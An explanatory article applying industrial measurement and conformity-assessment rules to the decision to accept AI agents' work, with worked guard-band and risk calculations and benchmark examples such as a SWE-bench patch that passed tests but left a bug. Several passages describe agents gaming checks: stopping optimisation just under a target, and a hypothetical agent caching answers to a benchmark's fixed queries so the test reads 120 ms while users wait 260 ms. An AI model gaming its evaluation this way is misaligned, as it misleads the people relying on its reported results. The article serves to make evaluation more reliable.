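# Accepting an AI agent's work when measurement of success is uncertain

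## The decision to accept, and the vocabulary industry uses for it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps and produces a result, such as a change to a codebase or a reconciled set of accounts. Someone then has to accept or reject the result, and rarely has time to redo the work to check it. They rely instead on automated tests, a second model acting as judge, a human reviewer, or some mixture of these, all of which are sometimes wrong. Manufacturers have long made the same kind of decision about parts they measure with inexact instruments, and they have written rules for it.

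A bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, provides an example of the decision to accept an agent's work. A user had switched off the library's automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2). The program stopped with an error message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, although neither coordinate was imaginary. The bug report became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects that developers use to compare coding agents. An agent named CodeStory submitted a patch that passed every test in the files attached to the issue, so the benchmark counted the task as solved.

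Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compared this patch with the fix SymPy's own developers wrote. SymPy's safeguard against imaginary coordinates used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, Python treats that function's result as true whatever the number is, so every point looked imaginary. The developers changed the safeguard to check explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the safeguard whenever evaluation is off, which removes the user's error message but also lets through a point with the coordinate *i*.

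Someone who accepts this patch on the strength of the tests knows that the agent submitted it as finished and that certain tests passed, but not that the bug is gone. Nafis (2026) points out in *Decided or Open?* that tests can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right, so a patch that has passed every test but that nobody has reviewed has no established status. Even a failure is not conclusive, because a flaky test (one that passes on one run and fails on the next with the same code) or a broken build can make a correct patch fail.

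Newer models produce the same situation in other ways. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web browser qutebrowser in which the model Qwen3.8 decided that the program only had to accept a certain argument, and left the command suggestions disabled by default. That patch passed too. An end-to-end test, which exercises the whole program as a user would, covered the missing behaviour, but the evaluation software did not run it.

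Which of industry's rules for accepting measured parts still apply when the part is an agent's finished task and the measuring instrument is a test suite, a model or a human reviewer? What can go wrong with agents' work that those rules don't cover?

### Conformity assessment and its guides

Industry uses the term conformity assessment for finding out whether a product, process, system or person meets specified requirements. The main guide to doing this from an uncertain measurement is JCGM 106:2012, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). Seven international bodies founded the committee in 1997, including the standards organisations ISO and IEC and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which reissued the guide as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). JCGM 106 is now Part 4 of a series that begins with JCGM's *Guide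 to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023).

Laboratories also have a shorter companion, ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), usually cited as ILAC-G8. ILAC is the global association for the accreditation of laboratories and inspection bodies. It wrote the guidelines for laboratories that tell customers "pass" or "fail" and must satisfy ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. ILAC-G8 refers readers to JCGM 106 for the mathematics.

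These guides are based on the difference between the true value of a property and its measured value. An engineer can't observe the length of a steel gauge block directly, so they infer it from a micrometer reading, allowing for such things as thermal expansion and the instrument's calibration. Similarly, the correctness of the SymPy patch couldn't be observed directly and had to be inferred from the test result. JCGM defines measurement uncertainty, in plain terms, as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. Because some doubt always remains, "this item conforms" is an inference with some probability of being true given the measurement, which the guides call the conformance probability.

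Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a search page until its mean response time, for a fixed set of queries on a named server, is at most 200 milliseconds (ms). A benchmark run gives 192 ms. The standard uncertainty, written *u*, is the standard deviation that describes the doubt about this figure, here 5 ms. The expanded uncertainty, *U*, is usually twice *u*, so 10 ms. If the doubt follows the bell-shaped normal curve, the true mean response time lies between 182 and 202 ms with a probability of about 95 per cent. Most of that range is within the 200 ms limit, but its upper end is above it.

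The tolerance limit, here 200 ms, is the limit the true value must meet. The acceptance limit applies to the measured value, and the company can set it at a different number. The agent's work passes if the company accepts measured values up to 200 ms, but the same work fails if the company accepts them only up to 190 ms to allow for error in the benchmark. The 10 ms between the two limits is called a guard band, and choosing its width takes a separate calculation.

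The agent's work and the measurement are the same in both cases; only the company's decision rule has changed. JCGM 106 defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item, given the requirement and the measurement result. The same result can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one, so a customer who chose the rule after seeing the result could pick whichever one gave the verdict they wanted. ILAC therefore tells laboratories to agree the rule with the customer and write it down before the work starts.

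By this definition, "merge the patch if all tests pass" is an incomplete decision rule because it ties an action to a result without accounting for how far the result should be trusted. Industry has a rule called simple acceptance, which sets the acceptance limit equal to the tolerance limit, but according to OIML's text, its users normally have to consider the measurement uncertainty first and judge it acceptable for the purpose. The software counterpart would be a team that accepts whatever passes its tests because it has examined how often those tests let bad work through and judged that rate acceptable.

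JCGM 106 treats both the tolerance limit and the acceptance limit as business or policy decisions, not results of the mathematics. These decisions depend on what happens when quality falls short. It adds that producers and consumers often choose acceptance limits as part of an agreement.

A decision rule can also allow verdicts between accept and reject. JCGM 106 covers only acceptance and rejection, though it notes that one might also measure again. ILAC-G8 includes rules with four verdicts, with "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" for results close to the limit. For an agent's work, the obvious use of a middle verdict is to send the item to a slower, more careful reviewer.

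### Four outcomes

With two possible states of the item and two possible decisions, there are four outcomes.

| | The item meets the requirement | The item does not meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Valid acceptance | False acceptance (its probability is the consumer's risk) |
| **Rejected** | False rejection (its probability is the producer's risk) | Valid rejection |

Consumer's risk and producer's risk are named after the party that tends to bear the loss. A consumer who receives a bad item relies on it as if it were fit for its purpose. A producer whose good item fails the test cannot sell it. Each risk can be calculated for one particular item, given its test result, or for an item drawn at random from the whole process, and the two figures can differ widely.

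Accepting the SymPy patch was a false acceptance. Rejecting a correct patch because the build broke would be a false rejection. Whoever decides knows the row of the table (accept or reject) but not the column (whether the patch is correct). False acceptances are more likely to be discovered later, because a bad patch may break something, while a rejected patch is usually discarded and nobody learns that it was correct.

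JCGM 106 also calls false acceptance a "false positive" and false rejection a "false negative". These names can be confusing in software, where people who run bug-finding tools call a reported bug a positive. To them, a false positive is a warning about code that is fine, which is close to the opposite of false acceptance. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

### Producer, consumer and check when the worker is an agent

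Metrologists wrote these guides with voltmeters and water samples in mind. Applying their terms to agents is an adaptation that neither guide makes. The general definition of measurement leaves room for it, though, because JCGM allows the measured property to belong to a virtual object and the measurement to be essentially a computation.

An item of work is one finished task that an agent hands over, and it corresponds to one manufactured part. The check, which corresponds to the micrometer, is whatever inspects the item before acceptance. The producer is whoever supplies or runs the agent, and the consumer is whoever relies on the result. The agent corresponds to the factory machine. Its behavior determines how much of the work is good, but its owner pays for rejected items.

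One firm can be both producer and consumer. A software company that runs a coding agent on its own product pays for its engineers to trace and repair the damage from false acceptances, and for good work to be redone after false rejections. Because both risks fall on one budget, they are easier to trade against each other, but they remain separate probabilities with separate costs. The person who accepts the work need not be the consumer. For example, a developer who merges an agent's patch into an open-source library decides on behalf of everyone who installs it.

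The setting that ILAC-G8 covers also involves a laboratory, which measures the item and applies the decision rule. The customer specifies the rule and therefore, ILAC argues, takes the risk of a wrong verdict. With agents, it is less clear who fills the laboratory's role. The producer or consumer may run the check, or the agent may run the tests and report the results itself. An agent may then be able to affect the evidence about its own work, a problem that does not arise with gauge blocks.

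To find out how often a check is wrong, someone has to compare its results with a slower, more trusted verdict, called a reference judgement. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review agents' patches that had already passed the benchmark's automated tests. Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source project and decide what goes into it, and these four did not know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. Their verdict is more accurate than the tests, but it has errors of its own, so it is not the true value.

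### Measured quantities and yes-or-no properties

Some requirements on an agent's work limit a measured quantity, such as a response time of at most 200 ms, while others concern a yes-or-no property, such as whether a patch is correct. The industrial rules suit measured quantities far better, because JCGM 106 covers items with a single measurable property, expressed as a number and defined closely enough to have essentially one true value.

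The search page fits that description, as long as the company has kept the queries and the server the same. The guide also assumes that whoever made the measurement has corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. If the benchmark server is faster than the one customers use, every measured time will be too low by a similar amount. The runs will agree closely, so a *u* calculated from their scatter will be small, but the page may still be too slow.

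Unlike a time in milliseconds, correctness as a yes-or-no property has no scale, so it has no standard uncertainty and leaves no room for a guard band in the original sense. The table of outcomes and both risks still apply, because they need only a true state and a decision. Two frequencies replace *u*: how often the check passes wrong work, and how often it fails correct work. Some checks do return a number, as when a model acting as judge gives a patch 0.83 out of 1. A team can set an acceptance limit on that score, but there is no tolerance limit on the same scale to compare that limit with, because the score is evidence of whether the patch is correct, not a measure of how correct it is.

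"Correct" also has to be defined before anyone can count errors. The maintainers in METR's study could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written. Accepting a poorly written patch that works counts as a valid acceptance if the requirement is working code, but as a false acceptance if the requirement is code that the project would merge.

JCGM 106 defines a specified requirement as a need or expectation that is *stated*, but many expectations of software go unstated. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a task that requires an agent to reorder some steps in a Python library. Users of that library often supply a generator, an object whose values a program can read only once. After the change, the library reads the generator twice and gets nothing the second time. One extra line of code prevents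 this, yet none of the eleven models in the study both completed the task and avoided the fault. The task description asked for the new order and did not mention generators. A patch that only reorders the steps therefore meets the requirement as written but breaks programs that supply a generator. Whether accepting it is a false acceptance depends on which unstated expectations count as part of the requirement.

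## Guard bands: moving the pass mark to allow for measurement error

The company with the slow search page needs a pass mark, the highest benchmark reading at which it will accept the agent's work. The true mean response time must be at most 200 ms, and the benchmark measures it with a standard uncertainty of 5 ms. The figures for this page are invented, but the method for setting the pass mark comes from JCGM 106. The first step is to calculate the probability that the page meets the requirement, given the reading.

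### The conformance probability

Call the reading *y*, the tolerance limit *T* and the standard uncertainty *u*. If the company knew little about the page's speed beforehand, nearly all its information comes from the measurement. JCGM 106 then describes the true value by a normal curve centred on *y* with standard deviation *u*. The page conforms if the true value is no higher than *T*, so the conformance probability is the share of that curve lying at or below *T*. To find it, count how many standard uncertainties separate the reading from the limit:

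z = (T − y) / u

The share of a standard normal curve below *z* is written Φ(z), and any spreadsheet will calculate it. So

conformance probability = Φ((T − y) / u)

For a lower limit, such as a minimum number of requests per second, the subtraction runs the other way, (y − T) / u.

A reading of 198 ms gives z = 2/5 = 0.4 and a conformance probability of 66 per cent. Although the reading is within the limit, there is about a one-in-three chance that the page is too slow. At 195 ms the probability of conformance is 84 per cent, and at 190 ms it is 97.7 per cent. OIML's edition of JCGM 106 applies the same calculation to a diode whose breakdown voltage must be no higher than −5.40 volts. A reading of −5.47 volts with an uncertainty of 0.05 volts gives z = 1.4 and a 92 per cent probability that the diode conforms.

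### Accepting everything up to the limit

Simple acceptance puts the pass mark at the tolerance limit. A reading of exactly 200 ms then passes, but *z* is zero and Φ(0) is one half, so the company will be wrong about half the time when it accepts such a page or rejects one that reads just over 200 ms. The guides also call this rule "shared risk" because the producer and the consumer each bear some of these errors.

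A better instrument, with a smaller *u*, narrows the range of doubtful readings but does not lower the worst-case risk of false acceptance, which occurs at the limit. Ferrero, Jetti and colleagues (2023) point out in *A method to consider a maximum admissible risk in decision-making procedures* that this risk is 50 per cent whatever the uncertainty, provided the curve is symmetrical. With a *u* of 5 ms, every accepted reading between 191.8 and 200 ms carries more than a 5 per cent risk of false acceptance. With a *u* of 1 ms, only those between 198.4 and 200 ms do.

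How much this matters depends on where the readings tend to fall. JCGM 106 observes that a process which rarely produces items near the limit offers few chances for a wrong decision. An agent's results might well fall near the limit often. If its instructions give 200 ms as the target and it can run the benchmark itself, it has a reason to stop optimising at 199 ms, where simple acceptance performs worst.

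### Guarded acceptance

The remedy is to put the acceptance limit *A* inside the tolerance limit, at a distance *w*, the width of the guard band:

A = T − w

Laboratories often set *w* to a multiple *r* of the expanded uncertainty, w = rU, most commonly with r = 1. For the search page, *U* is 10 ms, so the pass mark moves to 190 ms. A page that measures exactly 190 ms has a 2.3 per cent chance of being too slow, and any lower reading carries less risk.

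The company can also begin with the risk it will tolerate and work back to the width. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, lists the multiples of *u* that correspond to different risks when there is a single limit and the curve is normal. Applied to the search page, they give these pass marks:

| Highest risk of false acceptance for any accepted reading | Guard band | Pass mark |
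|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 200 ms |
| 10% | 1.28*u* | 193.6 ms |
| 5% | 1.645*u* | 191.8 ms |
| 2.3% | 2*u* | 190 ms |
| 1% | 2.33*u* | 188.4 ms |
| 0.1% | 3.09*u* | 184.5 ms |

A guard band lowers the risk of accepting bad work but rejects more good work. Suppose a page's true mean response time is 188 ms, comfortably within the requirement. The benchmark would fail it less than 1 per cent of the time under simple acceptance, about 34 per cent of the time with the pass mark at 190 ms, and about 76 per cent of the time with the pass mark at 184.5 ms. A guard band therefore makes most sense when false acceptance does much more harm than false rejection, or when the agent can easily make the page faster still. The risks in the table apply to one page with one reading. A company can instead set the guard band's width from the average risk over everything its agent produces, which requires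 a different calculation.

The 2.3 per cent figure reflects a default that ISO has since changed. JCGM 106, written in 2012, cites a band of 2*u* as the default in ISO 14253-1, the standard for deciding whether machined parts and measuring equipment meet their specifications. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), which adopts the 2017 edition of that standard word for word, requires a conformance probability of 95 per cent, and so allows a risk of 5 per cent. Shakarji and Phillips (2015), in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules*, calculated beforehand that the change would in most cases shrink the guard band from 100 to 82.5 per cent of *U*. For the search page, that would move the pass mark from 190 to 191.8 ms. ISO confirmed its *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) at the last review in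 April 2023, so the newer default still stands.

ISO made the change to keep the risk constant. A band of 2*u* gives a 2.3 per cent risk only if no other limit is nearby. When a property has upper and lower limits that are close together, part of the curve can fall beyond the far limit too. In a UKAS example with limits at −4 and 4 and a *u* of 2, the usual multiple of 1.645 leaves a risk of 5.9 per cent, and reducing the risk to 5 per cent takes a multiple of about 1.8.

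The pass mark also depends on the shape of the curve. Ferrero and colleagues derive acceptance limits for several other shapes, and suggest simulation where no formula exists. If the true time were equally likely to lie anywhere within a fixed range around the reading, with the same *u* of 5 ms, a 5 per cent risk would put the pass mark at 192.2 ms instead of 191.8 ms. The shape hardly matters here, but it could matter a good deal for a page that is usually fast and occasionally very slow, because the normal curve underestimates how often such extremes occur.

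### Guarded rejection, and a verdict between pass and fail

Sometimes a wrong rejection is the error to avoid, and then the guard band goes on the other side of the limit. The example in OIML's text is a speeding ticket. A radar measures speed with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent of the reading, the limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver exceeded it. That level of confidence requires 3.09 standard uncertainties between the limit and the reading. Because the uncertainty grows with the speed, the threshold is

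100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

Drivers whose readings lie between 100 and 107 have probably broken the limit, but the evidence is weaker than the police require for a ticket.

JCGM 106 also describes a laboratory that screens livestock samples for the steroid nandrolone, with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory estimated its measurement uncertainty from only ten samples, so that estimate is itself uncertain. The guide therefore replaces the normal curve with the wider t-distribution, which raises the multiple for 95 per cent confidence from 1.645 to 1.83. A sample counts as suspect at 2.37 micrograms per litre or more. The same correction applies to benchmarks. If the company had estimated its 5 ms uncertainty from ten runs, its pass mark for a 5 per cent risk would be 190.8 ms instead of 191.8 ms.

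A company might use guarded rejection before it refuses to pay for an agent's work. To be 95 per cent sure that the search page is too slow, it needs a reading of at least 208.2 ms. To be 95 per cent sure that the page is fast enough, it needs a reading of 191.8 ms or less. If the reading falls in between, the company can't be that sure of either. ISO 14253-1 calls this range the uncertainty zone. A reading in the zone must be treated as a failure by someone who has to prove that the item conforms, and as a pass by someone who has to prove that it doesn't. Which of them should have to allow for the guard band depends on costs and contracts.

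A rule with more than two verdicts reports the zone openly. ILAC's version has four. With w = U, the search page would pass up to 190 ms, receive a "conditional pass" from 190 to 200, a "conditional fail" from 200 to 210, and fail above that. An outright pass or fail has at most about a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, while a conditional verdict can be wrong up to half the time. (Global ACI, which is replacing ILAC's documents with its own, has reissued these guidelines without technical changes, according to UKAS's *2026.06 Publications update* (2026).)

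For agents' work, "measure again" is probably a more useful verdict between pass and fail than "conditional pass", because a benchmark is easy to run again. UKAS gives an example in which a pressure must not exceed 120 kilopascals. A reading up to 120 passes, one above 130 fails, and anything in between is retested. The measurement uncertainty is capped in all three cases.

Such a rule must specify how to combine the new reading with the old one. Suppose the page's true time is 205 ms, all of the 5 ms uncertainty is random, and the company uses simple acceptance. The page passes a single run 16 per cent of the time. If the company allows up to five runs and accepts the page as soon as one comes in under 200 ms, the page passes 58 per cent of the time. If the company averages all five runs, the page passes about 1 per cent of the time. Stopping at the first pass saves one or two runs on average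 but lets through far more slow pages, so the decision rule should specify the average before anyone starts measuring.

### When the instrument is too coarse

Guard bands use up room, and sometimes there is not enough. The measurement capability index compares the room available with the uncertainty. For a property with an upper and a lower limit a distance *T* apart,

Cm = T / (4u) = T / (2U)

JCGM 106 shows that when the index equals 1, only readings in roughly the central tenth of the permitted range give a conformance probability of at least 95 per cent. The probability falls quickly as the index drops below 1. In one of the guide's examples, a motor oil's viscosity must lie between 12.5 and 16.3 square millimetres per second and is measured with a standard uncertainty of 1.8, which gives an index of about 0.5. A reading of 13.6 is well inside the range, but the probability that the oil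 conforms is only 66 per cent. Even a reading in the centre would give only about 71 per cent, so no guard band can achieve 95 per cent with that instrument. The laboratory has to find a better instrument or the customer has to accept more risk.

The index is less useful for a requirement with only one limit. A response time cannot fall below zero, so zero could be used as the lower limit of the search page's range. The index would then be 10, which looks excellent, but a reading of 198 would still leave a one in three chance that the page is too slow.

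Legal metrology, which covers instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps, uses the index to make simple acceptance safe. One rule in OIML's text accepts an instrument if its measured error is no greater than the permitted maximum and the expanded uncertainty is no more than a third of that maximum, which corresponds to an index of at least 3. The inspector needs no guard band because this cap on uncertainty keeps doubtful readings within a narrow range near the limits.

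JCGM 106 and UKAS differ on whether simple acceptance is a legitimate rule without a cap on uncertainty. JCGM 106 calls simple acceptance important and widely used, and says only that there is *usually* a requirement to consider the uncertainty first. It also describes electrical testing laboratories that closely control their instruments, temperature, procedures and staff, assume that the remaining uncertainty is negligible, and never calculate it. UKAS holds that simple acceptance is not a valid decision rule on its own, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires such a rule to take account of uncertainty, but that it can be part of one if it comes with a cap on uncertainty.

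UKAS supports this with an example in which the measured value is 0.5 and the permitted values run from −1 to 1. The item passes under simple acceptance however bad the instrument is. If *u* is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. The probability that it conforms falls to 37 per cent if *u* is 2, and to 8 per cent if *u* is 10. Some laboratories reply that the customer has agreed to bear the risk. UKAS answers that nobody can agree to a risk of unknown size. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, reach the same conclusion about "unconstrained" simple acceptance, but Greenwood works at UKAS, so this is not independent support. They add that "shared risk" is a misleading name when there are two limits, because an accepted item can then be more likely to fail the requirement than to meet it.

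With a single limit, the argument is weaker but still holds. An accepted reading then has at most a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, however poor the instrument, but the actual risk remains unknown. A reading of 192 ms carries a 5.5 per cent risk if *u* is 5 ms and a 44 per cent risk if *u* is 50 ms. UKAS's position seems stronger. Its condition is also easy to meet, because the customer only has to set a maximum uncertainty.

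### Why repetition stops helping

A company that finds a pass mark of 190 ms too strict can instead reduce *u*, most obviously by running the benchmark several times and averaging the results. If the errors are random and independent from run to run, they partly cancel, and the standard uncertainty of the average of *n* runs is u/√n. Averaging four runs reduces the standard uncertainty from 5 ms to 2.5 ms, which lowers *U* to 5 ms and raises the pass mark to 195 ms.

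But some errors are the same in every run, such as those from a test server that is faster than the one customers use. If the company knows its test server is 6 ms too fast, it should add 6 ms to each reading. Corrections are never exact, though, and the remaining error is the same in every run.

Suppose the 5 ms uncertainty has a 3 ms part that is systematic in this way and a 4 ms part that is random. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the pass mark for a single run is the same as before. Averaging four runs halves the random part to 2 ms but leaves the systematic part at 3 ms. The combined uncertainty is then √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 ms, and the pass mark is about 192.8 ms.

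| Number of runs | Pass mark if all the uncertainty is random | Pass mark if 3 ms of it is systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 ms | 190 ms |
| 4 | 195 ms | 192.8 ms |
| 16 | 197.5 ms | 193.7 ms |
| 100 | 199 ms | 193.9 ms |

The systematic error keeps *u* from falling below 3 ms, so the pass mark can never rise above 194. To raise it further, the company would have to learn more about the systematic error, for instance by running the same page on the production server.

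A team that calculates *u* only from the scatter of its readings leaves out the systematic part. After four runs, it would get 2 ms, set its pass mark at 196 ms, and believe its highest risk was 2.3 per cent when it was really about 13 per cent. After a hundred runs, it would get 0.4 ms and accept readings up to 199.2 ms, where the real risk is about 40 per cent. The extra runs make its decisions worse because they shrink the guard band without reducing the systematic error.

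### A guard band in a roll-out rule for an AI model

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) applies a JCGM 106 guard band to a trained AI model rather than to an agent's finished task. The model locates a person underground from distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, which an ordinary smartphone can record. The researchers trained models in a historic silver mine and tested them there again 34 months later, with a newer phone. The models had learned 95 location classes, each a stretch of tunnel, usually with a walking direction, but only 42 were still accessible by then.

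Platte and colleagues' rule for rolling out a model after such a gap has two conditions. The first limits the share of predictions that point to places no longer accessible to 27.9 per cent, half the 55.8 per cent expected from random guessing. They describe the difference between these figures as a guard band in the sense of JCGM 106. The second sets a minimum for precision, which is roughly how often the model is right when it names a location. They trained the same configuration many times and required the 5th percentile of precision to exceed a multiple of chance. With the stricter multiple of ten, the threshold was 0.238. The leading candidate passed both conditions, with a 95th percentile of 19.8 per cent for misdirected predictions and a precision of 0.392.

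Platte and colleagues state that only the ceiling on misdirected predictions has a guard band. The precision condition compares an estimate directly with its threshold, so it is a form of simple acceptance. They calculate that a guarded version would need at least 59 trainings. Each training has a 95 per cent chance of landing above the true 5th percentile, so the chance that all *n* of them do is 0.95 to the power *n*. With 59 or more trainings, that chance is below 5 per cent, and the worst result can serve as a cautious lower bound on the percentile. The candidate had 299 trainings, the worst of which reached 0.381, so it would have passed the guarded version too.

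The guard band they did use follows JCGM 106 more in form than in substance. Its width is half the chance level, a round fraction unrelated to any measured uncertainty, so it corresponds to no stated risk of accepting a bad model. The limit is still stricter than chance, and they set it openly.

The study also illustrates a limit of repetition. For the stable configurations, the middle half of the repeated trainings differed by only 0.012 to 0.015 in precision. The locations that happened to be in the test had a much larger effect, moving the candidate's result by about 0.08 in either direction. More trainings cannot reduce that uncertainty, because every trained model is tested on the same 42 locations. The researchers also could not say how much the result would vary between walks through the mine, because they had recorded only two.

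A normal curve would not fit the results of one configuration at all. In 34 of its 77 trainings the model collapsed and predicted a single location every time, while the others mostly worked. The mean precision was well above chance, but hardly any training came out near it, so a guard band calculated from the mean and standard deviation would be based on a result that almost never occurs.

### What the method needs

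All these calculations require a scale, so they don't work for yes-or-no properties, and ISO 14253-1 applies only to properties expressed as quantities. UKAS covers tests without a scale, such as classifying an item's smell, but its example rule for them has no guard band around the result. The rule specifies how to prepare the sample, limits temperature and time, and requires the examiner to show at least 99.5 per cent reliability in a daily proficiency test. The nearest equivalent for an agent's patch would be to let a model act as judge only while its error rate on cases with known answers stays low enough. Setting a threshold for a judge's score, which has no units, is a separate problem.

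The method also needs a value for *u* that covers systematic errors as well as scatter. A company can estimate this with some work for a benchmark on its own servers. It is harder when a team takes over a benchmark somebody else built, because the sources of systematic error may be undocumented.

Finally, the uncertainty must not change from item to item in unknown ways. JCGM 106 describes a series of water samples, each measured with the same procedure and the same *u*. Known changes are manageable, as with the radar. If *u* varies but the laboratory can evaluate it each time, UKAS advises calculating the conformance probability case by case, because no fixed pass mark would suit every case. An agent can break this condition in a way that a water sample cannot, for example by speeding up the search page with stored answers to the benchmark's fixed queries. The benchmark then reads 120 ms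 on every run, while customers with other queries wait 260 ms. The company's uncertainty of 5 ms came from pages that did not do this, so it does not account for an error of 140 ms on this one. A pass mark of 190 ms, or even 150 ms, would let the page through.

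## Specific and global risk: one piece of work, or the agent's whole output

The guard band described so far limits the risk for one search page with one reading. A company whose agent speeds up hundreds of pages may care more about how many slow ones it accepts in total. JCGM 106 defines specific risk as the probability that the decision on a particular item is wrong, given its measured result. Global risk is the probability that an item drawn at random from the process will be wrongly accepted, or wrongly rejected, calculated before the item is measured.

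For an accepted item, the specific consumer's risk is one minus the conformance probability, so a page measured at 195 ms has a risk of 16 per cent. For a rejected item, the specific producer's risk is the conformance probability. A single reading is not enough to calculate the global risk, which also depends on what the process tends to produce.

### Combining the process with the measurement

OIML's edition of JCGM 106 gives the global consumer's risk as a double integral:

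R_C = ∫∫ g₀(η) h(ηₘ | η) dηₘ dη

Here η is the true value and ηₘ the measured value. The integral runs over every true value outside the tolerance limits and every measured value inside the acceptance limits. The global producer's risk, R_P, is the same integral over true values inside the tolerance limits and measured values outside the acceptance limits.

The factor g₀(η) describes process variation, or how often the process produces an item whose true value is η. The factor h(ηₘ | η) describes measurement error, or how often an item with that true value gives the reading ηₘ. Their product is the joint probability density of that true value and that reading, and the integral adds it up over all the combinations in which a bad item gets a passing reading.

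Simulation gives the same answer without calculus. Puydarrieux, Pou and colleagues (2019) describe a French guide that uses it in *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*. A computer draws a true value from the process, adds a random measurement error, applies the acceptance limits and records whether the decision was right. Over many rounds, the shares of false acceptances and false rejections approach R_C and R_P. They also point out that if a process never produces a bad item, the consumer's risk is zero however poor the instrument.

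JCGM 106 works through the calculation for a supplier of 1,500-ohm resistors, each of which must be within 0.2 ohms of that value. The supplier measured a sample with a very accurate meter and found a normal spread with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, which means that about 90 per cent of the resistors conform. A more consistent machine would cost too much, so the supplier inspects every resistor with a faster meter that has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms. It accepts readings within 0.18 ohms of 1,500, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 ohms on each side. The integrals give a consumer's risk of 1 per cent and a producer's risk of 7 per cent. For an average 100 resistors, that means:

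| | Conform | Do not conform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 83 | 1 | 84 |
| **Rejected** | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Inspection reduces the share of shipped resistors that are bad from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the supplier throws out 16 resistors, 7 of which were good.

The 1 per cent is an average, and some accepted resistors are much riskier. The guide doesn't calculate the specific risk for a resistor that reads 1,500.18 ohms, exactly at the acceptance limit, but we can do so with the formulas in its annex. They average the reading with the centre of the machine's output, weighting each by one over its variance. This gives a best estimate of 1,500.162 ohms, with a standard uncertainty of 0.038 ohms, and a probability of about 16 per cent that the resistor is out of tolerance. The reading alone would give 31 per cent. The average is so low because most accepted resistors read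 well inside the limits and have almost no risk of being out of tolerance.

A manufacturer can also choose an average risk and work back to the acceptance limit. In another of the guide's examples, the error in a ball bearing's motion must be less than 2 micrometres, and 4.2 per cent of bearings fail this requirement. The manufacturer wants bad bearings that pass inspection to make up no more than 0.1 per cent of production. The equation has no simple solution, so the guide calculates R_C for a range of guard bands. An acceptance limit of about 1.7 micrometres meets the target, with a producer's risk of about 7.5 per cent.

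The same method works for the search pages. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the true mean response times of the agent's pages follow a normal curve centred on 180 ms with a standard deviation of 10 ms. About 2.3 per cent of pages are too slow for the 200 ms limit. With the pass mark at 200 ms, the company wrongly accepts 0.6 per cent of all pages and wrongly rejects 2 per cent. Moving the pass mark to 190 ms reduces wrong acceptances to 0.02 per cent but raises wrong rejections to 16 per cent. A company that cares only about the average might well decide against the guard band, even though a page measured at exactly 200 ms has a 19 per cent chance of being too slow.

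### The same risks for a yes-or-no check

Adapting these formulas to a test suite that simply passes or fails a patch takes no integrals. A single number replaces the curve for the process: the base rate *p*, which is the share of the agent's work that is correct before any check. Two numbers replace the curve for the measurement. The acceptance rate for correct work is *s*, and the acceptance rate for wrong work, also called the check's false-acceptance rate, is *f*. Then

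consumer's risk = (1 − p)f

producer's risk = p(1 − s)

share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + ps)

A hypothetical check accepts 95 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of wrong work, so *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.10. The table shows what happens to 10,000 items of work at different base rates.

| Base rate | Items accepted | Wrong items among them | Share of accepted work that is wrong | Share of rejected work that is correct |
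|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 8,650 | 100 | 1.2% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5,250 | 500 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2,700 | 800 | 30% | 1% |

The check is the same in every row. When the base rate of correct work falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 1.2 to 9.5 per cent, only because there is more wrong work for the check to miss. When the agent is very good, most of the work the check rejects is correct.

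The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the check, the odds that an item is correct are p/(1 − p). A pass multiplies them by s/f, which is 9.5 here. If the agent's base rate is 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 1 before the check to 9.5 to 1 after a pass.

People often confuse these percentages. At a base rate of 0.5, a vendor could truthfully quote three error rates for this check: 10 per cent (the share of wrong work that it accepts), 5 per cent (the share of all work that is both wrong and accepted) or 9.5 per cent (the share of accepted work that is wrong). The confusion appears even in JCGM 106. Its glossary defines global consumer's risk as the probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted, which sounds like *f*, but its formula corresponds to (1 − p)f. In the ball-bearing example, a producer's risk of 7.5 per cent is described as meaning that 75 of every 1,000 bearings that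 *fail* inspection are good, but the guide's own formula gives 75 of every 1,000 bearings *inspected*. The inspection also rejects about 41 bad bearings per 1,000 inspected, so nearly two thirds of the rejects are good.

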